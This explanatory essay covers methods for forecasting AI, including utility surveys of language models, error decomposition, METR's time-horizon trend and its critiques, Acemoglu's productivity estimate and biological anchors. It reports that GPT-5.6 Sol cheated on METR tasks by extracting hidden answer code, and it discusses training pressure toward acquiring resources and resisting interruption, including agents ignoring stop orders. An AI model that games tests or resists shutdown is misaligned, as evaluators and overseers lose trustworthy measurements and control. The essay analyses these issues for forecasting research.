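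This is evidence against the view that language models answer such questions haphazardly. It is weaker evidence that they pursue goals, because choosing between two sentences is very different from working for weeks to bring about an event. Different companies' models also became more alike as they grew, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. A predictor that absorbed the same widespread human opinions would show the same pattern.

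Some results don't fit either picture neatly. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly. An ideal agent with reason to hide its values could behave like this, but so could a predictor that plays different characters in response to the two questions, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

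### Inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues asked whether AI systems fail because they consistently do the wrong thing or because they do different things each time. They gave the same question to a system at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and *variance* measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. Another that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have the same average squared error, but only the first is systematically wrong. The researchers used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, and measured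 the share of the error that came from variance.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, though not every model on every task. The share of error due to variance rose as the systems reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer-than-usual reasoning were still less consistent, though about as accurate as the rest.

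The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic on easy questions but tended to be less systematic on the hardest ones, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to copy a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to move towards it consistently.

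Random error, or variance, can fall even as its share of the total error rises. If a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 8, and a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, the large model has less of both, but the share of error due to variance has risen from 50% to 80%.

Developers can also reduce variance by averaging several attempts. If the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 12, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 3 and leaves the bias unchanged, so variance falls from 75% to 43% of the total error. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging reduces variance, but they point out that a system acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt.

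Their results count against forecasts that treat every failure as the skilled pursuit of a wrong goal. They are weaker evidence about whether a system has a goal at all, since a student who guesses differently each time on a hard physics problem may still want the right answer very much. The tests also had clear correct answers, and the researchers saw no serious mismatch between those answers and what developers had rewarded. Ideal-agent forecasts are mostly about cases where developers reward the wrong thing, and the researchers themselves worry that systematic error will dominate in those cases as systems become more capable.

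The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues tested how well a utility function predicted the option a model chose more often. If a model chooses x over y in seven attempts out of ten, it counts as preferring x, and the utility function can still fit well despite the other three choices. A system can therefore have a stable average preference and still act against it quite often, especially in a long task with many chances to do so. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so their percentages may not apply to the newest systems.

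### Where the ideal agent helps

The ideal agent model is most useful for predicting which direction training pushes a very capable system. If developers reward success at long tasks, and a system does better with more money, more computing power or no interruptions, training will favour gaining these resources and avoiding interruption unless developers penalize that behaviour. This forecast doesn't require the system to be perfectly consistent, and random errors don't reverse it. Developers can weaken the pressure by rewarding the system for stopping when asked, so the forecast depends on how they train it.

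The ideal-agent model does not predict when the pressure will overcome a system's mistakes, or how often a present system will give in to it. A company that wants to know how often its coding agent ignores an order to stop has to give the order many times and count the failures. If the agent obeys in all of 1,000 independent trials, the company can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.3%, but only for situations like those in the trials. Testers can use the model to help choose the situations, for example by including some in which the agent would have to abandon a nearly finished task.

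## Extending a trend line: the length of tasks AI can do

Counting an AI system's successes and failures can also show how fast such systems are improving. METR measures a system's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Forecasters have since extended the trend in time horizons to predict when AI will manage work that takes a person a month or a year, and some numerical models of AI timelines use the time horizon as an input.

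The hours in a horizon measure how difficult a task is, based on how long it would take a person, not how long the AI spends working. A system with a two-hour horizon usually completes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The horizon reduces everything about the system to a single number.

### From test results to one number

METR's current set of tests, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, and estimates the length of those tasks by taking the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt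 as a success or a failure.

METR summarizes these results with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The odds of success are (h/t)^β, where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's 50% horizon and β (beta) determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is ½.

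On METR's first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and, as The Decoder reported, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

### From one number to a forecast

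The second step ignores the individual tasks. METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log h = a + b × date.

A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of (log 2)/b. Extending the line gives a forecast.

The result depends on which systems the line has to fit. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) gives three doubling times for three starting dates, and a horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Extending each trend from that point gives very different forecasts:

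| Systems included | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 1,600 hours | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 255 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 70 hours | July 2028 |

METR counts 167 working hours as a month, so the forecasts for November 2027 range from less than two weeks of work to more than nine months. The highest forecast is 23 times the lowest, but the dates in the last column, when the horizon reaches one month, span only about a year and a half. A forecaster who needs to know roughly when AI will cross some threshold can therefore tolerate more doubt about the doubling time than one who needs to know what AI will be able to do on a particular date.

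The doubling time estimated from each window is also uncertain. For systems released since 2023, METR's 95% confidence interval is 107 to 161 days, which extrapolates to task lengths of about 120 to 600 hours in November 2027. METR reports no interval for systems released since 2024.

The right window depends on why progress sped up, which the data can't show. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration that seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. Companies train these models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Using the 88.6-day figure assumes that whatever began in 2024 will continue at the same pace until late 2027, while using 196.5 days assumes that the next two years will resemble the average since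 GPT-2.

The slope may also have changed again. METR later found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which would make a line fitted to systems from before October 2025 too shallow. But METR warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Errors in the measurements

Even with the same window, the choice of tasks affects the slope. When METR replaced its first set of 170 tasks with the current 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher later ones made the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. With the old doubling time, the middle forecast in the table would be about 114 hours instead of 255.

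In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had been penalizing steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

The same post shows that, near the limits of the data, fitting a logistic curve can give a system a lower score for doing better. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. Those failures make the curve shallower, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours.

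Excluding the tasks that METR has made public reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR doesn't think the drop is a sign of cheating. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few long ones that involve optimizing a program, which it is generally good at. With so few long tasks, skill at one type of problem can add hours to the result.

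The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely than others to be too high, just as the highest scorers in an exam are more likely than others to have been lucky. Correcting for this would reduce the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, according to one very uncertain method.

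These errors have a fairly small effect on a forecast's date. At 88.6 days per doubling, a system whose true horizon is 20% lower than reported is only about a month behind the trend. But overestimating only recent systems' horizons raises both the forecast's starting point and its slope. Suppose Opus 4.5's true horizon is 20% lower than reported, and a forecaster draws a line to the reported value from a correct value two years earlier. Correcting the error would reduce the fastest forecast for November 2027 by 36%, from 1,600 hours to about 1,000.

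ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, separately tested the effect of uncertainty in human times. Plausible systematic errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This is more reassuring about past growth than about forecasts, since lengthening the doubling time from 88.6 days by 10% would cut the two-year forecast by about 40%. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times understate the length of those tasks, and horizons have grown faster than METR estimates.

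### A constant chance of failure

A 50% horizon doesn't tell a company how long a task it can safely give to an AI, because most companies need a higher success rate. With an extra assumption, a forecaster can calculate the horizon for any other rate. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an AI might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If λ (lambda) is the failure rate, the probability of getting through a task of length t is

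P(success) = e^(−λt).

The probability of success, e^(−λt), equals 50% when t = ln 2/λ = 0.693/λ, and 80% when t = ln 1.25/λ = 0.223/λ. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.223/0.693 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, whatever the failure rate λ is. The model is easy to test because λ is its only adjustable number.

METR's values for GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed when they appeared, allow a second comparison, and METR's March post a third:

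| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 231 minutes | About 70 minutes |

Every prediction is too high, and those for both versions of Opus are too high by more than a factor of three. However, the published values come from logistic curves, which METR thinks make 80% horizons too short. When METR tried other curves for Opus 4.6 and adjusted for errors in the human times, the 80% horizon was between 0.17 and 0.23 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to 0.32 but still well below it.

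The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. If each attempt at such a task had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

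Ord's model can easily accommodate such differences if it has more than one failure rate. Suppose an AI fails at a rate of once an hour on half of all tasks and once every 20 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon is then 2 hours 15 minutes and its 80% horizon is 28 minutes, close to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Many other mixtures would fit as well, so this doesn't prove that there are two kinds of task. As with the fast and slow worlds earlier, the mixture doesn't behave like a constant rate, because if an AI has lasted an hour, that is evidence that the task is one of the easier ones.

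The constant rate may describe a single task reasonably well, but it is a poor way to convert a 50% horizon into an 80% horizon for a varied collection of tasks. For Opus 4.5, it would have predicted 80% reliability on 93-minute tasks, while METR's curve put the chance of success at about 66%.

### A curve that levels off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) also challenges the straight line itself. It fits an S-shaped curve to the horizons of the 15 leading systems in METR's older data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Such a curve grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. METR had reported that this kind of curve put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, months before their paper appeared.

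Ge and colleagues' curve typically missed by about 5 minutes (a mean squared error of 27), and METR's exponential by about 18 minutes (a mean squared error of 340). But METR chose its line to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimized errors in minutes. A 10% error for the latest system, whose horizon is 173 minutes, adds about 300 to their sum of squared errors, while a 100% error for GPT-4 adds only about 29. Their curve therefore had to fit the newest systems well, and errors on the older ones mattered little. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it.

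They also proposed a second model to explain a possible slowdown. In it, a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and the boost it gets from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-shaped curve. Several such curves in succession can look like one long exponential, because a new technology takes off as the previous one levels off. They estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless somebody made another breakthrough of similar size.

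METR replies on its website that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown, and that small changes in early data can lead to very different estimates of where an S-shaped curve will level off. The second point is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate, but it doesn't show that the trend will never level off.

Results from later systems are strong evidence against the simpler curve. An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. The leading systems released just before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same tasks within six months. Its margin of error was wide enough to leave some doubt about whether it had passed the ceiling, but Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours left very little.

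The two-component model has been tested for less time, because its forecast hardly differs from METR's until July 2026. METR published new results in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. That counts against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for tasks a computer can mark. Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show that the exponential forecast was fragile, and one failed curve doesn't refute that.

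### Whether equal steps are equally hard

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, accept the exponential trend but question what the hours mean. To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, replaced this assumption with a flexible curve fitted to the results of 26 AI systems. In a more elaborate version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, which depends on its human time, its family of similar tasks and chance.

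They compared these models with a version of METR's model that uses the same β for every system. They divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and had it predict success on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was the test once. They scored the predictions with proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score when she states the probability she believes. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If an AI has a 60% chance of success, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while a forecast of 80% has a worse expected score of 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28.

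Both new models did better than METR's on all 12 scores Nguyen and Fithian calculated. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the new models and METR's give nearly the same results.

The improvement occurred because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

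Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The straight line may therefore describe the growth of AI ability well, even where the labels in hours are misleading.

Extending that line to 1,600 hours assumes that ability will keep growing at the same rate, and that the relation between human time and difficulty will stay roughly the same far beyond the longest task in the data. Nobody has tested the second assumption. Tasks of 100 hours might be hardly any harder for AI than tasks of 30 hours, in which case the horizon would rise sharply, or so much harder that it would stall.

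### Three values for one system

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) called even its enlarged task set "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, and from May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June went worse. As METR (2026) reports, the system cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts, and gave three results:

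| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The first follows its usual rule, but a system that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the results for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative. METR judged from other benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

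The GPT-5.6 Sol result is not evidence for any of the three trend lines, because its confidence intervals are too wide. Extended seven months from Opus 4.5, the lines give about 28, 17 and 11 hours. The 11.3-hour value almost exactly matches the slowest line, while the 71-hour value is far above even the fastest.

### Untidy work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and to have a clear test of success. Real work often has neither feature. METR found that the AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

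The November results include some work of this kind. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This omission most weakens forecasts of when AI will take over AI research, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research and no program can score that choice.

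In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside companies show a large and growing gap between benchmark forecasts and real work. OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, which suggests a 50% horizon of around two or three hours on this work. METR's corrected horizon for Opus 4.6, which it added to its chart in February, is about 12 hours.

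Part of this gap may exist because the two organizations count hours differently. METR's times are for people who are new to the task, whereas an OpenAI researcher knows the project and would do the same task faster. A task that OpenAI counts as three hours might count as six on METR's scale. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also notes OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If they now hand over harder ones, the success rate understates the progress, and the gap may not be growing as Naam claims. Even so, it would take a large correction to turn two or three hours into the day or more that the trend lines give for October. Naam is right that forecasters should use such data now that companies publish them.

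### Reliability and cost

Some tasks are worth giving to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, according to METR (2026). Such high reliability matters most for work where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, such as calculating a payroll. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, which it estimates would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks themselves containing errors.

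A formula can't replace the missing tasks. For Opus 4.5, METR's logistic curve implies a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, while a constant failure rate implies about 4 minutes. The two models differ by a factor of nearly 40 at 99%, even though they agree exactly at 50%. A forecast of when companies will hand over payroll to AI therefore needs evidence beyond the 50% trend, even if that trend continues perfectly.

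Repeated attempts can make up for low reliability if correct answers are easy to recognize. An AI with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. But GPT-5 always failed at about a third of tasks near its horizon. If it always succeeds at another third and has a 50% chance per attempt on the rest, four attempts raise its success rate from 50% to only 65%.

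The horizon also leaves out what the AI costs. Suppose a task takes a person two hours at $100 an hour, or $200. An AI attempt costs $60, plus $50 for half an hour of a person's time to check it. At a success rate of 50%, each success takes two attempts on average and costs $220, so the person is cheaper. At 80%, the cost per success falls to about $138. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore have very different effects on employment.

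These costs can be large. OpenAI reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% from September, and that the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers would, but an ordinary company whose researchers used agents as heavily would face a substantial expense. Forecasts of adoption and wages therefore need to account for the price of using agents as well as the length of tasks they can do.

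### Other work and longer projects

Horizons outside software can be much shorter. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at its screen, and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A forecast about office work in general will be unreliable if it takes its date directly from the software graph. The gap may matter less if the forecast allows for a delay. A horizon 100 times shorter is between six and seven doublings behind, a delay of less than two and a half years at 131 days per doubling. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other areas, but the slopes may not stay similar.

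Forecasts of month-long or year-long projects are also hard to base on METR's tasks because those tasks don't involve working with other people. A person on a nine-month project usually asks colleagues for help and changes the plan when a manager objects. METR says its data can't settle whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets a manager's usual feedback, or do the whole job alone. Someone who forecasts a 1,600-hour horizon for November 2027 therefore has to say which of these the AI will be able to do, and support that with evidence other than the trend line.

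## Deciding how many parts a numerical model should have

A straight line through AI time horizons needs only a starting point and a slope. It leaves out the price of chips, the size of research budgets and AI's help to AI researchers, any of which could change when AI can complete a nine-month project. Adding these parts may remove an error, but each requires at least one more number, which can introduce a new error if it is badly estimated.

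### Why detail can hurt

The formula that splits an AI system's mistakes into bias and variance also works for forecasting models, with one extra term:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias and variance here describe a set of forecasts, rather than repeated answers to one question. Each is the forecast a model would give if a forecaster fitted it to a slightly different version of the past. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict, such as the effect of a fire at a chip factory. It adds the same amount to every model's error, so forecasters can ignore it when comparing models.

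Simple models tend to have more bias because they leave out things that matter, while detailed models tend to have more variance because their extra adjustable numbers partly fit random noise in the data. Suppose a simple model has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, and a detailed one has a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 6. Ten times as much data would typically cut each model's variance to a tenth without changing its bias.

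| | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error | With ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| Detailed model | 0.25 | 6 | 6.25 | 0.85 |

An extra part is worth adding only if it reduces the squared bias by more than it raises the variance. Going from the simple model to the detailed one reduces the squared bias by 3.75 but raises the variance by 5, so the detailed model predicts worse even though it describes the world better. It would need about a third more data to predict as well as the simple model.

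Forecasters can't measure a model's bias directly, and its fit to past data is a poor guide, because extra adjustable numbers never make the best fit worse. A curve with eleven adjustable numbers can pass exactly through eleven data points, however random they are, but its prediction for the twelfth will often be far off.

### Evidence from other fields

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared two ways of combining several pieces of information into one prediction. Regression gives each piece the weight that best fits past cases. Dawes's alternative puts the pieces on a common scale and adds them with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome (1 would be perfect) for three of his examples. The fitted weights were tested on cases that had not been used to choose them.

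| Prediction | Cases | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 111 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Graduate students' grades | 90 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Whether a psychiatric patient had neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights did better with about a hundred cases and worse with several hundred, consistent with the formula. Using them still requires assumptions about which pieces of information matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

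In *Simple versus Complex Forecasting* (2015), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that compared simple forecasting methods with complex ones. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers, and complexity raised the error by an average of 27% in the 25 that gave figures. But Green and Armstrong had long advocated simple methods. They also called a method simple if its users could understand it, and a method with many parts can still be easy to understand.

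The M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started, are a fairer test because entrants submit forecasts before they see the answers. The M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000 time series, mostly from business and economics. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than a plain average of three standard smoothing methods. But the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, beat that average by nearly 10% by combining exponential smoothing, which gives recent figures more weight than old ones, with a neural network that learned from many series at once.

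Two years later, machine learning dominated the M5 competition. Entrants predicted sales of about 3,000 products at ten Walmart stores, using over five years of daily sales figures along with prices and holidays. The winner was more than 20% more accurate than the best simple benchmark. But complexity did not guarantee success, since over 90% of the 5,507 teams failed to beat that benchmark. The winner also made each forecast by averaging six models with equal weights, an approach in line with Dawes's support for equal weighting.

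Complex methods gained the advantage when they had thousands of related series to learn from. The data available for AI forecasting are much closer to Dawes's small samples. METR's original trend in time horizons rested on about a dozen AI systems, and there is only one history of AI development to learn from. Having so little data is a good reason to start with a simple model.

These studies mostly tested predictions about cases much like those in their data, so their results aren't a good reason to stop at a simple model. In the Walmart competition, for example, the customers whose purchases were being forecast didn't change how the stores were designed. If AI systems take over AI research, a straight line may be badly biased however little its slope varies. A part that could completely change the answer may therefore be worth including even if its value is very uncertain.

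### Two factors: AI and productivity

The economist Daron Acemoglu used one of the smallest models in the debate about AI. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, asks how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks:

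4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

If producing something costs $100, AI affects $4.60 worth of the work and saves 66 cents. This calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving times that activity's share of output. The theorem is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the savings grow. If AI halved the cost of 60% of tasks, and each product still needed the same tasks in the same amounts, multiplying the saving by the share would give a productivity gain of 30%. But a product that used to cost $100 would cost $70, so the same resources could make 100/70 = 1.43 times as much, a gain of 43%. At Acemoglu's values the difference is negligible.

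Each factor is the product of two numbers. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) replaced these numbers with estimates based on their own reading of the evidence.

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Aghion and Bunel's central value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those where using AI will pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 0.57 | 0.57 |
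| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

(Acemoglu later lowered the labour share slightly, which gives 0.66%.) The estimates differ by a factor of nearly ten because the first three inputs differ by factors of 3, 2.2 and 1.5, and these factors multiply.

With so few inputs, a reader can quickly see where the two sides disagree. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at its current cost, and Aghion and Bunel point out that using it for a whole decade assumes AI won't get cheaper. They let the cost of computing fall by 22% a year, which brings the share to about half and seems clearly better than assuming no change. Their 60% is easier to dispute. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, so they have to assume that the share of economic output is similar. For labour costs, they include an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster with AI. Acemoglu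 had left it out because it tested only one narrow task.

Others have used much the same framework with different numbers. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic used records of how people use Claude to estimate that AI would add 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, compared with Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.06. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's two factors but counts a wider range of occupations as affected.

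None of these changes adds new products or faster research to the formula, which covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. Suppose, for example, that research normally raises productivity by 1% a year, and AI makes research 10% more effective. That adds about 0.1 percentage points a year, or 1% over ten years, which is more than Acemoglu's entire estimate. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research and say their figure may therefore be a lower bound, though weak competition among AI suppliers could push the true figure below it.

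Acemoglu thinks even 0.7% may be too high. The early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where success is easy to recognize, and he expects smaller savings on harder ones. He therefore reduced the estimate to less than 0.55%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The economist Tyler Cowen comments there that a gain of 0.71 percentage points would be plausible, but Acemoglu's first draft predicted a gain of 0.71% over the whole decade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, still gave Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55%.

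Such a low estimate is easy to refute if it is wrong. If AI added 0.7 points to productivity growth in a single year, it would exceed Acemoglu's forecast for ten years. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision of the aggregate figures was beginning to show gains from AI. Distinguishing these gains from an ordinary upswing will take several more years of data. For now, Acemoglu's model is a reasonable way to estimate the savings from AI tools like those of 2023. It cannot set an upper limit on AI's effect on the economy, because the effects it omits could be larger than everything in the formula.

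### Brains as a measure of computing power

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) was for several years the most influential model of when advanced AI would arrive. Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model works as follows:

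1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs. Her central figure was 10¹⁵ operations per second, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.
2. Use the brain and other biological quantities as "anchors" to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce that requirement over time as algorithms improve. She assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
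4. Estimate how much computation the largest project could buy each year, from the price of chips and the amount people are willing to spend.
5. For each year, calculate the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

The anchors give very different estimates. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in the 10⁹ seconds it takes a person to reach 32, having grown up and learned an occupation. If training an AI is more like repeating evolution, the forecaster has to count the operations performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight and the evolution anchor only 10%. Another 10% went to an anchor based on the size of the human genome, and 65% to three versions of a calculation for a neural network that runs on roughly as much computation as a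 brain. The last 10% covered the possibility that all six anchors were too low. The median date was around 2050.

Uncertainty about the brain has a large effect on the forecast date. Suppose the price of computation and the amount required each halve every two and a half years, while spending stays the same. The computation a project can afford, as a share of what it needs, then grows tenfold about every four years, so the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ corresponds to a difference of about 17 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, concludes that modest changes in the biological estimates can move the forecast by decades. It also reports finding no systematic attempt by outsiders to replicate or stress-test the model. Language models mostly drafted the review, and researchers checked it.

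In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. He argued that an AI will not work the way a brain does, so how much computation the brain uses is almost no guide to how much an AI needs. Similarly, an engineer could not have predicted the date of the first aeroplane by working out how much energy a bird uses. He also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 and expected a supercomputer to match the human brain by 2010. Supercomputers reached the speed Moravec had specified, but nobody knew how to make them think.

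Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. This is a fair defence of the evolution anchor. If blind selection produced human intelligence with 10⁴¹ operations, engineers could presumably do so with no more, provided they could recreate the conditions. But that upper limit is too generous to give a date of 2050, which comes mainly from the neural-network anchors and their weights. Cotra had to choose these by judgement, and Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to them.

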